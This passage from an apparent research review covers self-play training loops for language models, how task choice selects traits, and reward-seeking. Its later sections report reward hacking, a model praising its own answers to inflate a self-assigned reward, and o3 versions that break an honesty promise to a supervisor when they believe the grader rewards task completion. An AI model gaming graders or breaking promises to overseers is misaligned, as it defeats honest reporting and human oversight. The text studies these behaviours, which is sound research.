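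However, the ordering within each pair is an assumption that nobody checks case by case. The solver and the proposer start as the same model, so in early rounds the solver's answer may be only slightly more likely to be better. Combining partial answers can introduce contradictions. It also probably produces longer answers, which could teach the judge the same bias that SCOPE had to correct. Chu and colleagues expect the two kinds of pair to be reliable at different stages of training and to make up for each other's weaknesses.

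J-Zero's judge also gets its first standards from earlier training on preferences, because it begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model. After that, designers control its standards only through the rules for building pairs. Liu, Qi and colleagues note that some other systems periodically return to questions with known answers to recalibrate the verifier. They warn that without this, a system risks "self-delusion", in which its own verdicts look fine while its real performance quickly gets worse.

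### Tasks and scores in simulated worlds

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent from Google DeepMind that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a fine-tuned version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Gemini also proposes the agent's tasks and scores its attempts.

Gemini proposes a task that the agent can probably do from the current state of the game. If the agent is next to a campfire, for example, the task could be to put the fire out. After the agent tries, Gemini scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

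A game's internal data could often show whether the fire went out, but DeepMind deliberately doesn't use them because nothing similar is available in the physical world. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted these instructions until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of videos in a small sample. They can also steer the choice of tasks, for instance by telling the task-setter which skills the agent lacks. They therefore have more control over the scores than in J-Zero, even though Gemini assigns each one.

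To test the scoring on its own, DeepMind replaced Gemini's tasks with a fixed set written by people for ASKA, a game the agent had not trained on. Over several rounds, the agent's scores rose above 50 on the whole set, and on some tasks it outscored recorded human play. The same judge supplied the reward and these scores, so part of the increase could reflect behaviour that Gemini scores more highly even though it is no better. Scoring the human recordings in the same way makes the comparison more informative but doesn't rule this out. For example, an agent could beat a person's score by moving more directly while completing the task no better.

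### A model that names its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model scored its own answers without being given any criteria, whereas DeepMind's researchers told the judge what to look for. The October 2026 experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, and 2,400 fixed prompts, mostly about the model itself. The prompts included questions about its feelings and the risks of AI, as well as moral dilemmas. The model answered each prompt 16 times. After each answer, a follow-up message asked it for a reward from 0 to 9, and that number became the reward for the answer.

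In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues let the model choose the tasks and used Python to check the answers. Zhong instead fixed the tasks and used the model to determine what to reward.

Zhong ran two versions of the follow-up 30 times each, with 600 training steps per run. One version told the model that it was in training and could use the opportunity to shape itself, then asked what reward it wanted. The other just asked it to grade its answer. In both versions, the model's reply to the follow-up was rewarded only for containing a valid number, so naming a high number earned nothing extra.

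Even so, training favours answers that the model tends to rate highly. Suppose the model gives 15 of its 16 answers an 8 and the last one a 9. Under the usual GRPO formula, the last answer gets the same advantage as the only correct answer among 16 in RLVR, so a one-point difference that may be arbitrary can affect training as much as a verified correct answer. The same parameters produce both the answers and the ratings, so a change in one can alter the other.

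All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed human-like feelings, some expressed bliss or love for the universe, and one sounded like a Party loyalist. Another produced meaningless strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Trained versions identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". The personas were mostly consistent from one question to the next.

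One model learned to praise its answer within the answer, writing "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." If the model then reads this praise before scoring the answer, the praise can raise the reward without improving the answer. This is reward hacking, even though the same model writes and scores the answer.

The claims about feelings are weak evidence about what is happening inside the model. Before training, when asked whether it had feelings or was conscious, it said no every time. Afterwards, many versions said yes, and a few said they were suffering. But many of them had started saying yes to almost any question, and Zhong excluded the worst cases from part of the analysis. Zhong thinks a model of this size is probably not a being whose welfare matters morally, but stresses how little anyone understands the question.

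Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the variety comes from the self-chosen reward and how much from the unusual prompts or the small model. Runs can also drift unusually far apart on questions about a model's own nature, since few of these questions have an answer that the runs could converge on.

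## What models choose to practise, and why the loop stalls

A model that can propose any task starts with whatever its pretraining made likely. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 tasks each, without giving any examples. They compared the tasks by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each model concentrated on its own range of meanings, so the choice of model already influences what gets practised.

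To measure variety, Yu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different kinds of item a collection contains. For n tasks, let K be the table of similarities between every pair, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and let λ₁ to λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. These add up to 1 and describe how the tasks cluster. The score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

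A set of four identical tasks scores 1, and a set of four unrelated tasks scores 4. A set with three copies of one task and one unrelated task scores about 1.75 rather than 2, because the second kind is rarer.

When given no examples, DeepSeek-V4 wrote the most varied tasks, but a thousand of them covered fewer kinds than the 175 example tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct. DeepSeek-V4's tasks scored 12.0 for variety, and the Self-Instruct tasks scored 20.0. GPT-5.5's tasks scored 11.1, and those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower.

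Yu and colleagues also used the pool as seeds for the proposer, in four ways. All four moved the proposer's tasks closer to the pool, and most made them more varied. Expanding on a few examples or rewriting a single one produced about as much variety as the pool itself. Drawing on the whole pool raised the variety score to 29.1, though the larger number of generated tasks may account for some of that lead over the pool. Seeds can therefore widen a proposer's range while pulling it towards the tasks that somebody selected. However, this experiment only prompted the models, and training could move a proposer further from its starting point or narrow its range.

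### What training changes in Absolute Zero

In October 2025, Chae and colleagues examined Absolute Zero with the 3B and 7B Coder models. They first asked whether self-play lets a model solve problems that the starting model can't, and measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 10% and the second 50%. With 16 attempts, the first reaches 81% and the second is still at 50%.

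The Absolute Zero models showed a mild version of this pattern. They did better than their starting models when given few attempts and slightly worse when given many, although the latter difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems mostly to have increased how often the models gave good answers they could already produce.

Chae and colleagues also argue formally that this limit is inherent in reinforcement learning, because training strengthens only answers that the model samples and so can't reach a solution to which the starting model gives zero probability. But a language model gives almost every text some probability, so in practice the limit applies to answers too rare to turn up during training. An answer that is too rare at first could become common enough after the model has learned something related. The argument doesn't rule out a slow expansion of ability, but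 the measurements showed no sign of one in these two models.

The tasks did get harder. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction questions from different points in training and had the 7B model attempt each one eight times, both before and after its training. Questions from later in training had lower success rates and drew longer answers. The trained model also adjusted its answer length to difficulty more than the starting model did.

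Meanwhile, the model's entropy fell. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. As entropy falls, repeated attempts become more alike, so reinforcement learning has fewer differences to learn from. In the 3B model, entropy stayed higher when the proposer was not trained. Chae and colleagues suspect that training both roles on the same parameters doubles the pressure to settle on a few responses.

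After training, 45.7% of the 7B model's parameters had exactly the same value as before. That share is lower than in comparable models trained with ordinary RLVR and higher than in models trained to imitate worked examples. The comparison models came from other groups, so variation in training length or step size may explain part of these differences.

The 50% difficulty target, tested last, slightly lowered accuracy. Chae and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that the proposer is the critical component for improvement. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that most of the gain remained when the proposer was untrained.

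### Different words, same question

In the fifth round of an R-Zero run, the 8B proposer was supposed to write competition-level mathematics. But one of its questions was how many batches Sarah needs to make 60 cookies if she uses five trays per batch and each tray holds 12 cookies (the answer is one).

In this experiment, Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of the decline happened between the first and second rounds. Average agreement among the solver's answers to a question rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the 8B model. The solver trains only on questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.7, so most of the new questions were too easy to use. The Vendi score stopped changing just as early.

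Two common checks did not detect the problem because both measures stayed flat throughout. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the questions share. The novelty rate is the percentage of questions whose embeddings are at least a set distance from every question in earlier rounds.

Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions get harder, but they measured this by giving the questions from every round to the same solver. The solver in the loop keeps improving, so the questions can still be too easy for it.

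In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in R-Zero's own repetition penalty. The penalty fell during training, suggesting that the questions were becoming more varied, but repetition rose both within and between rounds. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to what worked in an earlier round without being penalised. Rewording a question also avoids most of the penalty.

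To catch reworded repeats, R-Diverse has a code model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then compares the programs. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits produces much the same program as one about vehicles and their wheels. R-Diverse also compares new questions with those from earlier rounds, and reduces the proposer's reward if a question is too close to any single old one or to the old ones on average. The 4B model's average mathematics score reached 52.6 after five rounds, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a related remedy, Prism, which divides the embedding space into regions and rewards the proposer for continuing to cover them across rounds.

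Dineen and colleagues' own remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks random tokens instead of applying a penalty. A penalty lowers the reward for a frequently used template, but may not lower it enough to stop the proposer from using that template, whereas the proposer can't use a blocked token. The table compares the 8B runs in the fifth round.

| | R-Zero | With 25% of tokens blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
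| Questions in the useful difficulty range | 510 (6.4%) | 1,408 (17.6%) |
| Of these, well-posed | 465 | 1,112 |
| Of these, with a correct stated answer | 163 | 325 |
| Different tokens used by the proposer | 1,881 | 2,868 |
| Solver's average score | 39.4 | 43.8 |

The solver had started at 38.9, so five rounds of the unmodified loop raised its score by half a point. GPT-4.1-mini judged which questions were well-posed, by a far looser standard than the stronger model that Li, Huang and colleagues used on R-Zero's questions, so the figures for well-posed questions are best read as a comparison between the two columns.

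Dineen and colleagues tested the effect of the questions separately from the rest of the loop. They had another model check the answers in both fifth-round sets, kept the questions whose answers matched, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The new model's average score rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with R-Zero's questions and to 41.3 with the more varied ones. Variety helped, but even the repetitive set produced most of the gain once its answers had been checked.

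Adding variety doesn't always help. The 4B solver did worse with 25% of tokens blocked and gained only one point with 15% blocked. Dropout also lowered the score when an 8B proposer wrote for a 4B solver. Drawing tokens more randomly, a simpler way to add variety, failed because at high randomness settings the proposer couldn't write enough valid questions to fill a batch.

### Learnable information

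Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play stalls when its data stop supplying *learnable* information, meaning patterns the current model doesn't yet know but could pick up. Variety alone doesn't guarantee such information, since a thousand different strings of random digits would teach a solver nothing.

A model can teach itself things it doesn't know, even though rearranging its existing knowledge creates no new information in the classical sense. That knowledge can contain information that the model lacks the computation to extract. Setting a problem can be much easier than solving it, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring the product, and by working on such problems the solver may learn methods it could not use before.

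Liu, Qi and colleagues measure learnable information with epiplexity, a quantity from other researchers' recent work. They estimate it by training a model on the data and adding up

$$\sum_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token just before training on it, and qᵢ is the probability it gives to the same token once training is over. The sum is large if the model was often surprised at first and would no longer be. For a fair coin, no amount of training improves the predictions, so the sum is about zero. For the same letter repeated forever, the model catches on almost immediately and the sum stays small. A hidden rule that takes thousands of examples to work out gives a large sum. The ideal task is therefore somewhere between trivial and random, and where exactly depends on the model.

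Liu, Qi and colleagues tested this on Absolute Zero's three types of task. Induction problems, in which the solver has to find the program, contained much more learnable information than the other two types. Stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information. Larger solvers found more in the same data up to a certain size, beyond which the amount fell. The researchers think the largest solvers memorized the examples. During self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of growing, which coincided with a weaker solver and repetitive problems.

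They propose three changes:

- **Updating the other roles.** The proposer and verifier should benefit from the solver's improvement. Prism does this for the proposer by deriving a new one from the latest solver in each round.
- **Growing capacity.** The model should get more parameters or more time to reason as its tasks become richer.
- **Seeking outside information.** The proposer should look for material that fits the solver's current weaknesses. SPICE supplies documents, but Liu, Qi and colleagues object that a fixed collection will eventually be used up.

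The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is preliminary. The experiments were small, epiplexity is a new measure, and none of the experiments tested a system that combines all three changes. Liu, Qi and colleagues also concede that learnable information may not be useful, so epiplexity can't replace tests of what the solver can do.

### Practising recorded mistakes

DiagEvo, the September 2026 system that records the solver's errors, finds material for new tasks inside the loop. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the solver had to find x in log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but x must be greater than 5, which rules out the second. The solver checked this in one attempt but not in another, and DiagEvo recorded the cause of the error as a missing check after an algebraic step.

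Later questions targeted that cause in other forms. One was to find the sum of all solutions of √(x + 6) = x. In an early response, the solver accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1. In a later one, it checked both in the original equation, rejected −2 and answered 3. Average agreement on questions aimed at this mistake rose from 48% to 66% and then 75%. DiagEvo marks a cause as mastered when agreement exceeds 70%, and stops targeting it directly unless the mistake comes back. Because this rule measures agreement, it could also mark a cause as mastered when the solver has become consistently wrong.

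The chance that a new question is free, meaning that it targets no recorded mistake, is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1 + F/(kF_1)}$$

where F counts the recorded failures from causes that are still active, F₁ is that count after the first round, and k is a setting that people choose. The more unresolved mistakes there are, the more often the proposer has to write about them. Both kinds of question helped. With the 8B model, free questions alone gave a mathematics average of 69.5, targeted questions alone gave 70.1, and the mixture gave 72.3.

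DiagEvo delayed the stall but didn't prevent it. With free questions alone, the average score peaked in the third round and fell to 68.0 by the seventh, while with DiagEvo it peaked in the fifth and fell to 71.4 by the seventh. Wei and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by testing on 600 labelled questions, so the stopping point still depended on problems supplied by people. The gain didn't depend on a powerful outside teacher, since replacing the 4B model that diagnosed the errors with a 235B model added only one point.

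### Starting from random numbers

In all these systems, the proposer had been trained on an enormous amount of human text before it wrote its first task. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removes that text too, starting with two small models whose parameters are random. The proposer writes programs, and the learner practises predicting the next byte (a number from 0 to 255) of their output.

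The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its language has eight instructions: move left or right along a tape of numbers, add or subtract one, begin or end a loop, read, and write. Every string of instructions runs, so even an untrained proposer can't make a syntax error.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the proposer for output that was hard to predict, but then it could simply add random bytes. The reward they settled on is, in simplified form,

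$$r = |\,g \cdot \Delta\,|$$

where g is the direction in which the new output would push the learner's parameters, and Δ is how the learner has changed since the halfway point of its training so far. Output that the learner has mastered hardly pushes it at all, and noise pushes it in unrelated directions. INFUSER's reward also compares directions, but there 800 questions chosen by people supplied the target. Here the learner's own recent progress takes their place.

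The researchers then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on. The table shows results in bits per byte for models with one million parameters. Lower is better, and a model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would score 8.

| Data | Self-play | Random programs | Self-play with the reward reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 | 10.62 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 | 10.60 |
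| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 | 10.59 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 | 11.00 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 | 8.37 |

The learner had picked up regularities that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. Larger models and longer training improved the predictions along a smooth curve,

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that more computation doesn't lower. The exponents α were broadly similar to those for training on natural data. That similarity concerns the rate of improvement and not the level reached. Artificial text from randomly generated grammars, which people had designed to have a structure like that of language, worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech.

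The learner could also learn simple rules from examples, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers. Self-play also reduced the training needed on real data. On recorded sounds, a model that began with self-play needed 320 million bytes of training instead of 496 million, not counting the computation spent on self-play, although the final difference in accuracy was small. The researchers stress in Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) that the method can't teach a model facts about the world.

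Some human influence remained. Cowsik and colleagues picked the reward after trying several at small scale. They tuned the learning rate and other settings by how well the learner predicted web text and DNA, so the results on those two kinds of data are not completely independent of that tuning. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language, based on patterns common in programs written by people.

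One of those shortcuts triples a number and moves it to the next cell. The proposer used it to print 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, which Cowsik and colleagues list among the mathematical sequences it discovered. People had supplied the key step, but the discovery is still not trivial. The researchers found no sequence of this type in 164 million random programs with the same shortcuts available, while the proposer produced one within 256 rounds of training.

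### How much choice do proposers have?

Current proposers choose the details of their tasks much more freely than the kind of task. R-Zero's proposer wrote about Sarah's cookies without being told to. DiagEvo specified which mistake its proposer should target, but the proposer came up with the equation √(x + 6) = x. The range of tasks proposers choose from comes from pretraining, prompts and seeds, and the reward tends to narrow it to tasks that reliably score well. The range widened again mostly when researchers intervened, for example by blocking words or keeping a memory of old questions.

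Cowsik and colleagues gave their proposer the widest range of all, and its results depended heavily on the reward. When they reversed the reward's sign, the same procedure produced a learner that predicted real data worse than an untrained one. The mathematical sequences in the proposer's programs are also weak evidence of what it tended to write, because the researchers searched for five familiar families of sequences and did not report how common these were among all its programs.

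This evidence comes from training loops that used small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, or fewer than 25 million for those that started from random weights. A larger model might propose a wider range of tasks, but Yu and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to expect that from size alone. Even much stronger models produced only about a dozen kinds of task without guidance.

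## How a choice of tasks selects traits and goals

When a proposer concentrates on a few kinds of task, it affects the solver's traits as well as its skills. A trait here is any measurable tendency of a model's outputs. It becomes more common if it tends to accompany success on those tasks, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls this trait hitchhiking and measures it with an equation from evolutionary biology.

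Animal breeding is a familiar example. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

### The Price equation

Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, for instance 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. T is the average of s over the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. A training step makes some answers more probable and others less, and ω is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. If a step raises an answer's probability from 2% to 3%, its ω is 1.5. The trait level then changes by

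$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. The first term, selection, is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more probable. This term comes from subtracting the old trait level from the new one. The new level is the average of ωs over the old answers. Probabilities still add up to 1 after the update, so ω averages 1 and the old level, 𝔼[s], equals 𝔼[ω]𝔼[s]. The difference is 𝔼[ωs] − 𝔼[ω]𝔼[s], which is the covariance.

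The second term, transmission, covers changes in the same answer's score as training changes the model. It is zero for traits measured from the text, since a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the model represents the same idea.

Reward doesn't appear in the equation, but it influences ω. As a simplification, suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for that question and η is a small step size. If every answer either has the trait or lacks it, and the trait is equally common on all tasks, the equation becomes

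$$\Delta T = \eta\,T(1-T)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last bracket holds the average rewards of answers with and without the trait. A trait that no answer shows can't spread, so the starting model's habits determine what training has to work with. Whether an existing trait spreads or fades depends on the difference in reward, and that difference is an average over the tasks.

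### Changing the hints but not the reward

Three researchers at Cambridge tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Most of the training prompts included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The model earned a reward for answering correctly, whatever the hint. The versions of the experiment differed only in how often the hint was right. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

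They then gave each model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checked whether its wrong answers changed with the hint. They ran every version three times.

| How often training hints were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---:|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The trait of following hints appeared only when the hints were right more than 25% of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing among four options. This is probably because copying a good hint earns a lot of reward while the model still gets many sums wrong. The model didn't need the hints, since models trained without them reached 99% on questions that had none. Runs with equally accurate hints also had different results, so the reward and the hints' accuracy would not have been enough to predict whether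 a particular model would learn to follow hints.

The Price equation is true by definition, so the open question was whether a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. Here the estimates worked well. Averaged over the three runs, the final estimate for each version differed from the measured change by less than 0.016.

The same researchers also followed traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on school word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and tracked 15 of them. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers after the one they measured. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three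 to five updates, though accuracy kept improving afterward. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* stresses that this can explain an update but not predict it, because ω can't be calculated until the update has happened. The initial correlation with reward still gives a fair idea of the direction. People chose the tasks in all of these tests, so the results show that tasks can select traits, but not what happens when a proposer chooses the tasks.

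### A worked example with two kinds of task

A proposer's choice of tasks could reverse the direction of selection. Suppose half of a solver's answers begin with a guess about what the grader will check. This guess helps the solver concentrate on what counts in a family of hard tasks, but distracts it in a family of easy ones.

| | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success without the trait | 0.1 | 0.8 |
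| Success with the trait | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Effect of the trait | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average success | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Absolute Zero's reward for proposing the task | 0.8 | 0.25 |

People put together a training set that is 20% A and 80% B. The trait's average effect on reward is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times (-0.1) = -0.04$$

so training makes the trait rarer.

Now let a proposer write the tasks, drawing the two families in proportion to what Absolute Zero would pay for them, which is the solver's failure rate. A's share becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.25), or 76%, and the effect is

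$$0.76 \times 0.2 + 0.24 \times (-0.1) \approx +0.13$$

The trait now spreads, although the reward for solving a task has not changed. With a step size η of 0.1, the share of answers with the trait falls by about 0.1 percentage points per update under the human mix and rises by about 0.3 points under the proposer's mix.

The trait spreads only when A makes up more than a third of the tasks. R-Zero's rule gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right half the time. If it used true success rates, it would give A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 0.5. A's share would then be 44% and the effect about +0.03, so the trait would still spread, but roughly a quarter as fast. The formula for the proposer's reward therefore affects the solver's habits, even though it doesn't include them.

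Real proposers start with the mix of tasks they learned in pretraining, and training shifts it step by step, so they don't draw tasks in exact proportion to reward. The Price equation also describes this shift, if the "answers" are proposed tasks and the trait is belonging to family A. Suppose the proposer starts with the human mix of 20% A and learns with the same step size, and the solver's success rates stay fixed. A's share then passes one third at the 13th update. Until then the solver's trait becomes slightly rarer, so someone who checked early would see no cause for concern.

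In this example, the spread of the trait doesn't remove the conditions that favor it. Once every answer has the trait, the solver succeeds on 30% of A and 70% of B, and the proposer's rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. A would still make up 70% of the mix, and the trait would still help overall. This could change if the solver learned to do A well by other means, because the proposer would then earn less reward for A and the trait might stop helping there.

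The reversal also requires a trait that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A trait that helps on every task will spread under any mix of tasks, and the proposer can only change how fast it spreads.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* suggests a remedy but did not test it: subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that shows the unwanted trait. In the example, a penalty of 0.13 would roughly cancel the trait's advantage. If the proposer later wrote only A, the penalty would have to be 0.2, so one that worked at the start could become too small. Someone also has to anticipate the trait and be able to detect it.

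When a model writes its own tasks, changes in the tasks can be mistaken for changes in the model's traits. If the solver makes guesses about the grader more often on hard tasks, those guesses will appear to spread as the tasks get harder, even if its response to any given task is unchanged. The Cambridge researchers measured trait levels on separate prompts that stayed the same throughout, and a self-proposing system would need a similar fixed set.

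### From traits to goals

A habit that training strengthens on one set of tasks may carry over to others. According to Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, when a behaviour earns a high reward, the model gets better at it and becomes more likely to act on the motive behind it, in that setting and in similar ones. If one model checks its code because it wants the program to work and another because a grader might run the code, training strengthens a different motive in each.

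*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models how a trainer should account for such carry-over. The trainer chooses some situations and prescribes how the learner should act in them. The learner obeys in those situations, but it also adjusts its bias, meaning the way its preferences differ from the trainer's, and follows its new preferences everywhere else. Because the learner only partly gives up its old preferences, the trainer should usually overshoot. For example, a café owner whose new cook serves stingy portions might insist on overly generous ones for the few dishes they practise together, in the hope that the rest come out about right.

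The trainer should also pick situations partly for how training on them affects the learner in other situations, not only for the mistakes they fix directly. Gao and Wolitzky find that this advantage disappears if the learner's preferences could change in any way at all, because the trainer then can't predict what will carry over. A trainer can therefore shape goals by choosing tasks only if it knows something about how training carries over. A proposer rewarded for difficulty doesn't choose tasks to shape goals, even if it has this knowledge.

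### Why a wider range of tasks may not help

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was an effective way to stop agents from running right instead of pursuing the coin, because pursuing the coin then earned more reward. It is harder to remove reward-seeking this way, where a model does what it believes the grader rewards instead of what the task is meant to achieve.

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) uses reward hacking to describe unintended actions that score well, and reward-seeking to describe how the model arrives at its actions. A well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model would be reward-seeking without hacking if it saw that it could write the expected test results directly into its program, but solved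 the problem properly because it decided that a grader would probably notice.

The second model behaves well on every task where the grader is accurate and attentive. It earns the same reward there as a model whose goal is to do the task well, so the difference in the Price equation is zero. Where the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeker can earn more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the grader is reliable on 95% of tasks and that reward-seeking adds 0.4 to the reward on the other 5%. The reward-seeker's average advantage is then 0.02. Adding more tasks with a reliable grader shrinks this advantage but never makes it negative.

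This is why *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* predicts that widening the range of training tasks will not be enough to remove reward-seeking. The argument assumes that the model guesses the grader's preferences correctly and loses no reward by thinking about them. Bad guesses lower reward, and so does the extra thinking when long answers are penalized.

### Why a wider range of tasks may make it worse

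*Physics of RL* goes further and proposes that variety can favour reward-seeking. It uses a mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. In each environment, or kind of task, the language model has some probability of reasoning about reward, one level of skill when it does, and another when it doesn't.

During training, the probability moves towards whichever approach currently gets more reward, much as in the formula for trait levels above. Each skill improves faster the more the model uses it, and both skills have the same maximum. A model can therefore learn to do a task perfectly without thinking about reward, in the extreme case by memorizing a good action for every situation.

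With a single training environment, reward-seeking can win out over the direct approach if it starts out more successful and the direct approach doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win out if it starts out less successful but the model gets better at it fast enough.

When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one carries over to others, especially similar ones. A trick for factoring polynomials is of little use when sorting a list, but the question "what will the grader check?" applies to both. If reward-seeking carries over better than the direct skills do, the model gets extra practice at it in each new environment. Even a habit that is very rare at first can then become dominant, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer the habit, the more variety it needs. In the simulations, this relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so if making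 the habit ten times rarer tripled the variety needed, making it a hundred times rarer would require about nine times as much.

The result held up when environments differed randomly in how similar they were and how easily the model learned them. It still depended on assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the direct skills. Both assumptions are disputed. In the comments on the post, one reader thought it quite plausible that context-specific motives make the best strategies easier to find and learn. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied environments may therefore favour general habits of every kind, including careful reasoning or working out what the user needs, and reward-seeking would have to compete with those.

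*Physics of RL* did not test self-proposed tasks or train any language models. Its simulations run all environments side by side, whereas a self-proposed curriculum changes over time. The post does mention that some informal trials with curricula led to similar conclusions. The post recommends testing the idea on small language models in which researchers can measure, or even set, how much reward-seeking helps in each environment.

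In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Van der Weij and colleagues developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Debates about why a trait spreads in training have mostly relied on verbal arguments. The framework quantifies the competing training pressures so that researchers can compare and test those arguments. If a model starts to reason about its grader, for instance, developers want to know which pressure is responsible, because each calls for a different change to the training.

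The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even if total computation stays the same. To see why this could happen, suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one can be practised in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, that falls to 100. A strategy that works on every kind can be practised in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

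Apollo Research checked the framework on language models and several ways of training them. The prediction concerns how varied the tasks are, whoever writes them, so its implications for self-proposed training depend on the variety of tasks a proposer produces. If a proposer falls back on a few templates, as R-Zero's did, training would favour narrow tricks suited to those templates over general strategies. By the same argument, methods that restore variety could make reward-seeking more likely, and an open-ended system that kept producing new kinds of task indefinitely would have the most variety.

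A curriculum can vary its tasks without varying its grading. In Absolute Zero, Python checks every answer by the same few rules, and in SCOPE one frozen judge scores everything the solver writes. In both, whatever the solver learns about the grader helps it on every later task. That knowledge mostly leads to right answers in Absolute Zero, because there are few ways to pass Python's checks without solving the problem, but in SCOPE it led to longer and longer answers.

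### Reward-seeking in o3

Evidence from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, suggests that reward-seeking grows during training. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined versions saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether a model's behaviour would change if it had different beliefs about its grader.

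To change those beliefs, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbook pages that treated the desired belief as fact. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and the company's leadership or its users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simplest, but OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that models can distrust claims made there. A capable model may also take such a statement for a test.

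In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
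| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

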